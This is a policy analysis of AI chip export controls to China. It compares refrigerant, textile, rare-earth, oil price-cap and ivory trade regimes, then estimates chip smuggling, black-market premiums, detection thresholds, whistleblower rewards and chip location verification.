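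Trading greatly changed who held some of the EPA's HFC allowances. One importer, First Continental International, used seven times as many allowances for imports in 2025 as the EPA had issued to it. Some holders have left the HFC business and trade their allowances only for money. Neither is a problem for the climate. But a chip buyer that had passed screening for 5,000 H200s and then acquired permits for 35,000 would need a new investigation.

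The EPA can punish violators by taking away allowances, usually with a 50 percent premium for a first offence. EPA's *Administrative Consequences Under the HFC Allocation Rule* lists about 4.6 million allowances that the agency is revoking over five years from Honeywell's former refrigerant business, which produced and imported HFCs without using enough allowances. The penalty works well against a large company with many allowances to lose. But Bluon, a small importer, owed about 865,000 allowances for the same kind of offence, roughly 26 times what it received in a year. It can't surrender that many within any useful period, and a smuggler with no allowances can't surrender any. For those cases the EPA relies on civil and criminal prosecution, and it has worked with the customs service to check thousands of shipments.

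The official totals can't show how much gas came in unreported. They do show that the companies inside the system mostly obey it.

### Europe's refrigerant quotas

The European Union has limited HFCs since 2015 through quotas that companies can transfer. The quotas are measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so a tonne of a gas that warms the climate twice as much uses twice the quota. HFC supply fell by 47 percent on that measure between 2015 and 2019, according to the recitals of the new regulation the European Parliament (2024) adopted. In 2024 the quantity that companies reported selling into the market fell by 37 percent, to 1 percent below the quota, according to Refindustry's *EU reports 37% drop in HFCs placed on market in 2024* (2025).

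As the quota shrank, prices rose about tenfold. *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026), by EIA, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, puts the average quota price in mid-2025 at €16 per tonne. Companies pay the EU only €3 per tonne for new quota, according to *F-Gas Regulation* by EFCTC, an association of refrigerant producers. Whoever receives the quota keeps the €13 difference. If all of the roughly 43 million tonnes were worth the market price, recipients would keep about €560 million a year.

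A known quota price can also help inspectors spot suspicious sales. One kilogram of R404A, a common supermarket refrigerant, counts as 3.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the quota for it was worth about €63. EIA investigators in Italy received offers of R404A at an average of €38 per kilogram, less than the quota alone was worth. A company that had paid €3 per tonne for its quota could afford to sell at that price, but it would earn more by selling the quota and keeping the gas. A low price therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives inspectors a good reason to ask for the paperwork.

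How much gas enters illegally is uncertain. EIA calculated from 2018 customs data that up to 16.3 million tonnes were sold outside the system, more than 16 percent of that year's quota. EFCTC's *The Biggest Black Market You've Never Heard Of* (2020) put the figure at 15 million tonnes, based on the growth of Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours. TRT World reported that a later EIA investigation suggested illegal trade was equal to 20 to 30 percent of lawful trade. Both organisations have reasons to stress the problem, since EIA campaigns against HFCs and EFCTC's members lose sales to smugglers. Seizures are a poor check on these estimates. European authorities seized about 670 tonnes by weight in 2024, according to Refindustry. Even if all of it had been R404A, it would equal only 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

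The official finding that sales stayed 1 percent below the quota is therefore consistent with a large black market because, as EFCTC notes, nobody can count illegal imports from the reported data. Emissions are harder to hide, and by 2023 they had fallen about 33 percent from their 2014 peak, according to the EEA's *Hydrofluorocarbon phase-down in Europe*. So the quotas probably reduced the use of these gases, but by less than the reported sales suggest.

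The EU checks quotas for refrigerant gas at the border, but sellers generally don't have to prove afterwards that their gas came in under quota. Smugglers can bring gas in through a country with weak customs controls and sell it anywhere in the union. In a 2019 survey of car repair shops, the German state of Hesse found that about a quarter of one common refrigerant was illegal. Germany has required documents along the whole supply chain since 2021. Licensed traders can also exceed their own quotas, which an EIA campaigner called much easier than smuggling and very hard to prove. The incentive to cheat will probably grow in 2027, when the quota falls from about 43 million tonnes to 22 million.

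Chips should be easier to track than gas, because a cylinder can be refilled or relabelled, while a chip has a fixed identity that a registry could record. But the EU can tolerate some leakage because it aims to lower the total. If 10 percent of the permitted chips ended up in a weapons laboratory, BIS would have failed even with total exports below the cap.

### Hong Kong's traded textile quotas

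From 1974 rich countries limited clothing imports through the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, a set of agreements that fixed how many shirts, trousers and other garments each exporting country could send. The exporting governments divided the quotas among their own companies. Hong Kong gave most of its quota free to companies that had exported before, and let them transfer it to others permanently or for one year. Brokers dealt in the quotas, and prices changed constantly. Quota for a popular garment could add noticeably to the garment's cost, while quota in a category Hong Kong was not going to fill was worth almost nothing.

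This is the closest of the five to a chip permit market, since companies traded the right to export a physical product to one destination. The limits counted garments rather than their value, so exporters had a reason to fill their quotas with more expensive clothes. Evans and Harrigan's *Tight Clothing* (2005) found that binding quotas raised the prices of American clothing imports from Asia, partly because exporters shifted to more expensive clothes. Permits that counted chips instead of TPP would have the same weakness.

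American buyers with bargaining power seem to have captured part of the value of Hong Kong's export quotas, although economists had long assumed that the exporters kept it all. *Rent Sharing in the Multi-Fibre Arrangement* (Krishna, Erzan and Tan, 1994) tested that assumption with prices. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make, ship and clear through customs, and the right to export it costs $2. If American importers compete and exporters keep all the value, a comparable shirt should sell for $12 in the United States. If it sells for $13, somebody on the American side is keeping the extra dollar. The study found gaps of this kind. Differences in quality could explain some of the gap, although the study tried to allow for them. With chips, the seller has the bargaining power, so Nvidia would be more likely than its buyers to capture part of a permit's value.

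In mainland China, by contrast, officials decided which companies received textile quotas. When the quotas ended in 2005, exports surged and prices fell. Khandelwal, Schott and Wei (2013), in *Trade Liberalization and Embedded Institutional Reform*, found that new exporters drove most of the change. If the most productive companies had held the quotas, existing exporters should have grown most. They concluded that poor allocation by officials accounted for a substantial share of the productivity lost under the quotas. This supports the argument that officials are bad at judging which buyers would make the best use of a limited quantity, although Chinese textile officials may have favoured state companies for reasons that don't apply to BIS.

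Companies evaded tight quotas on Chinese clothes by sending them through places with spare quota or no quota and declaring a false origin. Rotunno, Vézina and Wang (2013), in *The rise and fall of (Chinese) African apparel exports*, studied African countries that could sell to the United States without quotas. Chinese exports of a garment to those countries predicted their exports of the same garment to the United States, but only where China faced a tight quota. They estimated that Chinese clothes passing straight through may have made up around half of these countries' clothing exports to the United States.

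Textile quotas differ most from chip controls in the harm they were meant to prevent. The importing countries wanted to protect their textile workers, who were affected in the same way whichever Hong Kong company sewed a shirt and whichever American wore it. Quotas could therefore change hands without anyone investigating the new holder.

### China's rare earths: from quotas to licences

China mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. For years it limited exports with quotas and duties. In 2010 it cut the export quota by about 40 percent, to roughly 30,000 tonnes, and prices outside China rose sharply the following year.

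An export limit raises the price foreign buyers pay, because they compete for less material, and lowers the price at home, where the rest has to be sold. When China limited its rare earth exports, this gap rewarded manufacturers for moving there and also rewarded smugglers. The Chinese government's white paper *Situation and Policies of China's Rare Earth Industry* (2012) compared China's export records with other countries' import records for 2006 to 2008. Foreign customs services had counted 35, 59 and 36 percent more in those three years than China had recorded. On these figures, between a quarter and a little over a third of the rare earths that arrived abroad had left China unrecorded. Some of the difference may come from how customs services classify goods, but the government treated it as evidence of smuggling.

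High prices also reduced demand. Foreign manufacturers ran down their stocks and found ways to use less, and mines opened or reopened in the United States and Australia. By 2012 exporters were using only a little more than half of the quota, and a limit that buyers no longer reach gives whoever sets it no revenue or leverage.

The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged the system at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and China lost in 2014. China had defended the quotas as conservation and the duties as protection against pollution. The WTO's judges found that the quotas served industrial policy, since they restricted foreign buyers more than Chinese ones. They also found that the duties broke promises China had made when it joined. China dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May.

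Licensing then became the main control. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them, and exporters had to show who would use the goods. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and some foreign car factories stopped work. Exports recovered as officials issued licences and the two governments negotiated. In October China announced much wider controls, including on products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, but in November it suspended them for a year.

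China thus moved in the opposite direction from the one being tested here. One reason was that a government can defend licences for goods with military uses as a security measure, which is legally harder to do for quotas or duties. Licences also let Chinese officials delay a shipment to an American arms company while approving one to a German carmaker. But harmless manufacturers faced delays too.

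Rare earths are a poor guide to how well a chip control could resist smuggling, because many small and sometimes illegal mines supplied the trade, while advanced chips come from a handful of factories. It is also hard to tell one mine's metal from another's after refining.

### A price ceiling on Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia set a ceiling of $60 a barrel on Russian crude oil sold to other countries by sea. They wanted to reduce Russia's earnings from the oil but keep it flowing, so that world prices would not jump. They had no power over sales between Russia and countries such as India, so they banned Western companies, which insured most of the world's large ships, from insuring, financing or carrying Russian oil sold above the ceiling.

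An insurer usually doesn't know what its customer's cargo sold for. The rules therefore let it rely on an attestation, a signed statement that the oil cost no more than the ceiling. Traders who know the price must keep the contracts and invoices, and companies further from the sale collect statements from those nearer to it. An insurer that accepted a false statement in good faith is generally safe from punishment. Since the end of 2023, companies have had to obtain a new statement for each cargo.

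At first the $60 price cap seemed to work. Russia's main export crude sold for less than that through most of the first half of 2023, but by late summer it was above the cap. The cap was also only one cause of the low prices. The EU stopped buying most Russian crude the day the cap took effect, so Russia had to ship its oil much further and offer discounts to Indian refiners. In *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap on Russian Oil Prices*, Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024) attribute the discount mainly to this embargo.

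Russian customs records show evasion of the $60 price cap from the start. Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, found that oil leaving Russia's Pacific ports mostly sold above the cap, and Western companies appeared to be involved in some of those shipments. Some attestations were therefore probably false. A seller could also report a lawful price for the oil and recover the difference by overcharging for shipping.

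Avoiding Western services altogether was more effective. Russia and its trading partners assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with unclear owners and little or no Western insurance. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, estimated that by mid-2024 these ships carried nearly nine-tenths of Russia's seaborne crude. The EU has since lowered its own ceiling, to $47.60 in September 2025 and $44.10 in February 2026, but this has no direct effect on ships that use no Western services. Governments have therefore turned to listing individual ships, and by October 2025 the EU had barred more than 550 of them from its ports.

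The attestations resemble the "low" risk ratings in Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications. Such statements help prosecutors afterwards, because a written lie is easier to prove than bad intent, but they do little to stop the sale itself.

The price cap on Russian oil succeeds if Russia sells just as much oil for less money. Chip controls are meant to limit China's access to the chips themselves, so a lower price for Chinese buyers would make things worse. The United States also has a stronger position in chips than it had in oil, because it controls the product. China can't buy a second-hand factory that makes H200s the way Russia could buy old tankers on the open market.

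### A legal sale of ivory

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned international trade in ivory from 1990. In 2008 it let Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe sell about 100 tonnes from government stocks to China and Japan. Supporters of the sale hoped that legal ivory would take customers away from poachers. Some supporters of licensed chip sales similarly argue that Chinese companies will have less reason to smuggle Nvidia's chips if they can buy them legally.

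In theory, a legal supply can either reduce or increase smuggling. It competes with the smugglers and lowers the price they can charge. But it can also make the product more acceptable to customers, and it makes smuggled goods harder to detect, since a carved tusk looks the same whether it came from a government store or a poacher.

In the working paper *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) tried to find out which effect was larger. They used records of elephant carcasses that rangers found at sites in Africa and Asia. The usual measure of poaching is the share of these carcasses that poachers killed. Hsiang and Sekar found that poaching jumped by about 66 percent when CITES announced the sale and kept rising afterwards. Seizures of ivory leaving Africa rose by about 71 percent. They found no similar jump in natural deaths, and Chinese economic growth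 did not explain the change.

The CITES secretariat and Fiona Underwood, a statistician who had worked on the same records, disagreed. Underwood objected that the analysis gave a site with a handful of carcasses as much weight as one with hundreds. In her view, a model that accounted for the number of carcasses showed a more gradual rise and no sudden jump in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar replied that their result held under other ways of weighting the sites.

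Both sides agree that poaching rose in the years after the 2008 ivory sale, until about 2011. It is hard to tell from the timing whether the sale caused the rise. The carcass records cover only one such sale, because they began after CITES allowed a smaller one to Japan in 1999. The 2008 sale also coincided with the financial crisis and rapid growth in Chinese demand for luxury goods. There is very little support for the original hope that 100 tonnes of legal ivory would noticeably shrink the illegal trade.

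Chips differ from ivory in ways that should favour a legal channel. Engineers buy H200s for their computing power, so legal sales are unlikely to make the chips more fashionable. Inspectors could also check a chip's serial number against a list of licensed ones. But if nobody keeps or checks such a list, 2,000 smuggled H200s could easily go unnoticed in a data centre with 10,000 licensed ones. The size of the legal supply also matters. After the 2008 ivory sale, CITES promised not to consider another from the same countries for nine years, so smugglers knew that the competition would not last.

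### The five systems side by side

| System | Number of sellers | Ease of tracing the good | Does harm depend on the buyer? | Evasion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerants, United States and EU | Few producers, many importers | Hard once the gas has passed the border | No | Up to a third of US sales of CFCs; about 15 to 30 percent of the EU's lawful HFC trade (all estimates uncertain) |
| Hong Kong textile quotas | Many manufacturers and traders | Moderate, but labels of origin are easy to fake | No | Chinese goods sent through other countries, perhaps half of some African clothing exports |
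| China's rare earths | Dozens of licensed exporters, many small mines | Hard after refining | Little under the quotas, a great deal under the licences | A quarter to a third or more of foreign imports unrecorded in 2006 to 2008 |
| Russian oil price ceiling | A few large producers, many traders | Ships are traceable, true prices are not | Little, because the aim is to reduce Russia's income | False attestations, and a shadow fleet carrying nearly nine-tenths of crude by mid-2024 |
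| 2008 ivory sale | Four governments | Hard after carving | No, the harm is to elephants | A 66 percent jump in poaching, disputed |

AI chips compare well with these goods in the first two columns. Two American companies sell most of the chips, and a registry could track each chip individually. If a government kept up that tracking after delivery, which the EU has failed to do for refrigerants, it could probably enforce a cap on lawful chip sales at least as well as the EPA enforces its cap on HFCs.

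The column on whether harm depends on the buyer is less encouraging. Trading worked smoothly for refrigerants and textiles, where the harm did not depend on who the buyer was. Where it did, governments added rules about particular parties. China now asks who will use its rare earths, and the EU lists the individual tankers that carry Russian oil. The refrigerant programmes are therefore good evidence that a permit system can limit total quantity at low cost, but they offer almost no evidence on whether it could keep chips away from a particular army.

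## How would prices and rewards change smuggling?

Smugglers already bring many AI chips into China despite export licensing. A charge or a cap would change how much they earn, because their profit comes from the gap between a chip's price in China and its price elsewhere. Checks on a chip's location and rewards for informants would change how likely smugglers are to get caught.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

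Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100 chip, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

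Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated this figure in two ways. The first method started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totalled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for unnoticed cases, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers inside China in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), which gave about 700,000.

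The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that has come to light, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a share of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

The known cases are uncertain too, and two make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but they explicitly trace only $510 million of them to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed has said it follows the law, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

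Two other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates, in H100-equivalents with 90 percent ranges.

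| Period | Other estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total to the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers. An error in CNAS's work would affect all three.

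Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 85,000 chips. But some of the gap may come from how customs services classify goods, as with China's rare earths, and some of the servers may not have contained controlled chips.

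Evidence about individual shipments covers much less trade. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade through public records, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in seven months. Together, these shipments and purchases are worth about half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures.

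### What does a smuggled server cost?

Accounts from early 2026 put the black-market premium on an H200 server at 50 percent, a figure that comes from one reseller. In the South China Morning Post's *China tech's GPU dilemma* (January 2026), he said that an eight-chip server was selling for about 2.3 million yuan ($330,000), roughly 50 percent above the official list price in mainland China. He had received "a couple of inquiries" in two days. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* credits the figure to the newspaper. The premium is measured against a Chinese list price of about $220,000, whereas black-market premiums are usually measured against the lawful price elsewhere.

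Premiums on Nvidia's more powerful B300 have since grown far beyond 50 percent. In April 2026 an eight-chip server was priced at about $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. *倒卖B300* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, put the American factory price at about $550,000 and the asking price in Shenzhen on 10 October at more than 17 million yuan. By early December the price was around 22 million yuan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays another South China Morning Post report. The table also includes a 2025 price for the older B200 from the technology site Notebookcheck.

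| When | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Compared with | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | B200 | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | US price | About 50% |
| January 2026 | H200 | 2.3 million yuan | Mainland list price | About 50% |
| April 2026 | B300 | About $1 million | $550,000 in the US | About 80% |
| October 2026 | B300 | 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) | $550,000 in the US | About 350% |
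| December 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan (about $3 million) | $550,000 to $1.2 million in the US | 150 to 450% |

The last row shows a range only because sources disagree about the American price. Freedom Bunker cites US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, while *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Washington Post investigation, gives $500,000 to $600,000.

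Many of the Chinese prices are only asking prices. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300 servers and completed no sales. At a hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, he found forty or fifty people, all middlemen like himself. Several brokers can quote high prices for the same server, or for one that doesn't exist.

### What a premium can and cannot reveal

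If smuggling were cheap and safe, competition between smugglers would push the premium on smuggled chips close to zero. A large, lasting premium therefore suggests that export controls make chips harder to get in China. It does not show how many chips arrive, because the premium can rise either when enforcement cuts supply or when Chinese demand surges, and in the second case smugglers may be bringing in more chips than ever.

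Tighter supply and rising demand probably both pushed up prices in 2026. The Financial Times attributed the increase to an American crackdown on smuggling and a Chinese customs freeze on lawful chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Use of AI models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December 2025 and early 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by The Standard. Servers with the A100, a chip more than five years old, also tripled in price, which suggests a general shortage of computing power and not just competition for the newest chips.

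A falling premium is equally hard to interpret. H100 prices on the Chinese black market fell in 2024 as supply improved and buyers waited for the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China*. The improved supply could have been a sign that enforcement was failing, but the wait for the H200 had nothing to do with enforcement. To tell these causes apart, officials would need to know how many chips were sold as well as the price, and estimates of that number are very rough.

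### When does smuggling stop paying?

Suppose a smuggler buys a server for $300,000 and sells it in China for $450,000. If he succeeds, he makes $150,000. If officials catch him before the sale, he loses the $300,000 server and pays a fine of twice the sale value, or $900,000, for a total loss of $1.2 million. Smuggling breaks even when the chance of getting caught, p, satisfies

p × 1,200,000 = (1 − p) × 150,000.

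Smuggling breaks even on average when p = 150,000 / 1,350,000, or about 11 percent. If officials catch more than one shipment in nine, it loses money on average.

More generally, with a purchase price C and a sale price S, the break-even rate is (S − C)/(3S). This rate can never exceed one third, however high the sale price in China rises, because the fine rises with it.

If the government opens a lawful channel with a 25 percent charge, and buyers bear all of it, they can get a licensed server for $375,000 and won't pay a smuggler more than that. The smuggler's profit falls to $75,000, and the break-even rate falls to 75,000 / 1,125,000, or about 7 percent. He may have to charge less than the lawful price, because smuggled servers come without Nvidia's official support.

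| Situation | Sale price in China | Break-even detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No lawful channel, 50 percent premium | $450,000 | 11% |
| Lawful channel with a 25 percent charge | $375,000 | 7% |
| 50 percent premium, but nobody can collect the fine | $450,000 | 33% |
| H200 server at the asking price of October 2026 | $900,000 | 22% |
| The October price, and nobody can collect the fine | $900,000 | 67% |

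The effect of a charge on smuggling depends less on its size than on who bears it. In the earlier Nvidia example, a 25 percent charge raised the price of a chip by only about 4 percent because Nvidia absorbed most of it. A 4 percent premium would make smuggling unprofitable at a detection rate of little more than 1 percent. But TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) suggests that Nvidia could pass on the whole charge when chips are scarce. A free licence would leave no premium, so a charge is better for enforcement than a ban but worse than free access.

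Replacing smuggled chips with licensed ones is a narrow kind of success, because licensed chips also add to China's computing power. If 200,000 lawful chips replaced 100,000 smuggled ones, smuggling would end but China would have more computing power. A lawful channel makes the rules easier to enforce by making them less strict, so officials still have to decide how many chips they are willing to let China buy.

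### Is the penalty really twice the sale value?

The law allows such a fine but doesn't require it. Section 4819 of title 50, part of ECRA, sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If BIS took the $300,000 purchase as the transaction, the fine would be at most $600,000 and the break-even rate would rise to 14 percent. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation, but prosecutors must prove the violation was wilful. A smuggler who fears prison will give up at a lower detection rate than one who thinks only about money.

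In practice, fines have been small. In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) finds that fines for all export violations since 1996 have had a median of $13 million a year, adjusted for inflation. He adds that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about a violation. Many smugglers are small resellers abroad, whom BIS cannot easily fine and who may not be able to pay. For them, the table's 33 percent figure is more realistic than its 11 percent figure.

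Even that assumes officials recover the server. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for verifying where chips are, reviews recent cases in which investigators pieced together the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then the smuggler has been paid. If he keeps the $450,000 and pays a $900,000 fine, he breaks even at a detection rate of 17 percent. If he never pays the fine either, detection costs him nothing on that shipment.

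Nobody knows whether the real detection rate is above or below these thresholds. The 25 percent that Epoch AI assumed is not comparable, because it includes chips that only a newspaper investigation uncovered, whereas a smuggler's risk depends on how often smugglers are punished. The continued trade suggests that many smugglers expect to make money, even if some are mistaken.

### Buyers who cannot use the lawful channel

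The fall from 11 to 7 percent depends on buyers being able to switch to licensed chips. When the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips at first appeared to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

The H200 has been a worse test of the idea. On the day the US government announced that it would allow H200 sales to China, prosecutors revealed a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, many of them H200s, according to The Wire China. A working legal channel should have undercut that business, but Beijing let few H200s in. Early in 2026 it authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, reported that the companies had not yet placed orders under those approvals.

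B300 servers carry the largest premiums, and buyers have practically no lawful way to get them because BIS presumes denial of licence applications for chips that powerful. Lawful sales of H200s could draw some customers away from smugglers, since a company that can't get a B300 may accept several weaker chips, but companies that need the most powerful chip for training will still buy from smugglers.

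Officials will also refuse some buyers, however high the fee. Most of the universities and institutes in the C4ADS records have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. A lawful channel might draw enough other customers away from smuggling networks to put some of them out of business, which would make it harder for such institutes to buy chips. But it would also supply more chips to Chinese companies that could resell them within China, where selling controlled American chips is not illegal. The evidence from ivory, though disputed, suggests that a legal supply does not always shrink an illegal one.

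### Renting computing power instead of buying chips

A charge on chips sent to China is also easy to avoid if Chinese companies can rent the same chips abroad, because the charge doesn't apply to chips that never enter China. Spread over four years of continuous use, a $7,500 charge on an H200 comes to about 21 cents an hour. Renting the same computing power from a data centre in Malaysia is therefore cheaper if it costs less than 21 cents an hour more than it would in China without the charge.

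The diversion estimates count only chips that physically entered China, so they leave out rented computing power. The first effects of the November 2026 remote-access rule suggest that renting had been an important substitute for buying. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that sellers soon offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19, while one reseller told the South China Morning Post that rents inside China had risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November.

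The $3 million price of a smuggled server would rent eight B300s for about six years at American rates, according to Freedom Bunker. Few companies would pay that much if they could rent freely. However, most of the rise in B300 prices came before the rule, so the rule can't be the main cause of the rise.

An export charge would have to cover rented computing power as well to work properly. One way would be to charge foreign data centres according to how much they rent to Chinese companies, though this would require the same customer records that BIS now asks for. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer if the United States demands it, but nobody can recall a chip from Shenzhen. This difference in control could justify a lower charge on renting than on exports, provided officials could see who was using the chips.

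### Paying people who report violations

Smuggling is easier to deter if more people have a reason to report it. Under the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a whistleblower whose original information led to a fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would also let foreigners claim awards, allow anonymous reports, and give BIS 60 days to decide whether a report is credible. BIS could use such rewards under the present licensing system, without charges or tradable permits.

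Suppose a ring sells 100 servers at $450,000 each and makes a $15 million profit. The maximum fine is $90 million, so a whistleblower could receive between $9 million and $27 million. Even the smallest award would be 60 percent of the profit, so the ring couldn't afford to pay everyone who knew about it to keep quiet. If five outsiders could report it and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 23 percent, twice the break-even rate for a 50 percent premium. A one-server deal would not trigger an award, because the fine would be only $900,000.

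The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The programme had paid more than $2.2 billion in awards by mid-2025. Since awards are 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, Grunewald calculates that whistleblowers had helped to produce between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. The SEC would presumably have obtained some of that money without them. In one case, three whistleblowers shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million. Research suggests that the programme has reduced fraud in financial reports and deterred insider trading, but Grunewald notes that its effect on lawbreaking is understudied.

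The SEC mostly pursues companies with money and offices in the United States. A reseller in Malaysia may have neither, and if nobody can collect the fine, the whistleblower gets no share of it. Supporters of rewards reply that large companies are also part of the supply chain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which may face a $1 billion fine for making chips that reached Huawei. The people who exposed it could have earned $300 million. Some insiders report without any promise of money, as in early 2025, when Singapore's police arrested three people over $390 million of servers after an anonymous tip. The supporters' argument is convincing for American server makers and distributors, but much less so for small foreign companies.

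Rewards might also lead people to stage or invent violations. Staging one with a partner would lose the pair money, because the partner's fine is larger than the award. An employee could in theory push an employer into a violation and then collect, but Grunewald knew of no such case in similar programmes. BIS could bar people who repeatedly file reports that are not credible. The bill also generally excludes compliance staff and auditors unless they first report internally and wait 120 days, which gives companies time to correct the violation.

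BIS's overloaded agents may also have no time to investigate more tips. Supporters expect insiders to provide better leads, with documents that shorten an investigation, and the bill would use fines to pay for the extra work. But under the House text, the programme's fund would receive only fines from cases that whistleblowers started. IAPS expected ordinary fines to provide the fund's first money, which this wording would not allow. The text would also let BIS spend leftover money on enforcement in general, giving it a reason to seek fines for the revenue. IAPS recommends limiting the money to awards and the costs of running the programme.

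The Senate passed its version of the bill, with changes, on 20 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from Senator Mike Rounds' office, says the vote was unanimous. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April, the latest House action listed in *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us. The bill was not among the three export-control measures that lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence bill in November. If the House doesn't pass it by early January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

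### Chips that can show where they are

A chip that regularly confirmed its location would reveal diversion within weeks instead of years. In the simplest method, a secure server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within five thousandths of a second, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres, because the signal has to go both ways. The method shows a chip's approximate location, but not who is using it.

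The proposal from rebuilding.tech would give chip companies a commercial reason to adopt security features. In places with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, it would cut the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly limit on licence-free orders from about 1,700 H100s per company to 200. Chips with certified security features would keep the higher limit. At $25,000 a chip, the extra 1,500 chips would bring the seller $37.5 million a year from each customer that bought the full amount. Chip companies would have to prove that their features worked, so BIS would not need to design or test them.

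That limit disappeared along with the Diffusion Rule, so the proposal would need a new reward. Faster licences for Malaysia or Thailand would be an obvious choice. rebuilding.tech does not recommend relaxing controls on China in return for security features, because a government with physical access to the chips might defeat those features.

According to the think tank American Compass, the Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory for advanced AI chips, rather than rewarding it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, but the final text was still under negotiation in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

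Industry executives said compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers, and trade groups warned that Chinese competitors would gain, according to Hindustan Times. Customers may reasonably dislike having equipment that a foreign government can track. One reply is that a time signal reveals only a rough location and no data. The objection that tracking is technically infeasible looks weaker than the commercial one, since Nvidia had privately told the bill's sponsor that it was feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report listed by Newsroom America.

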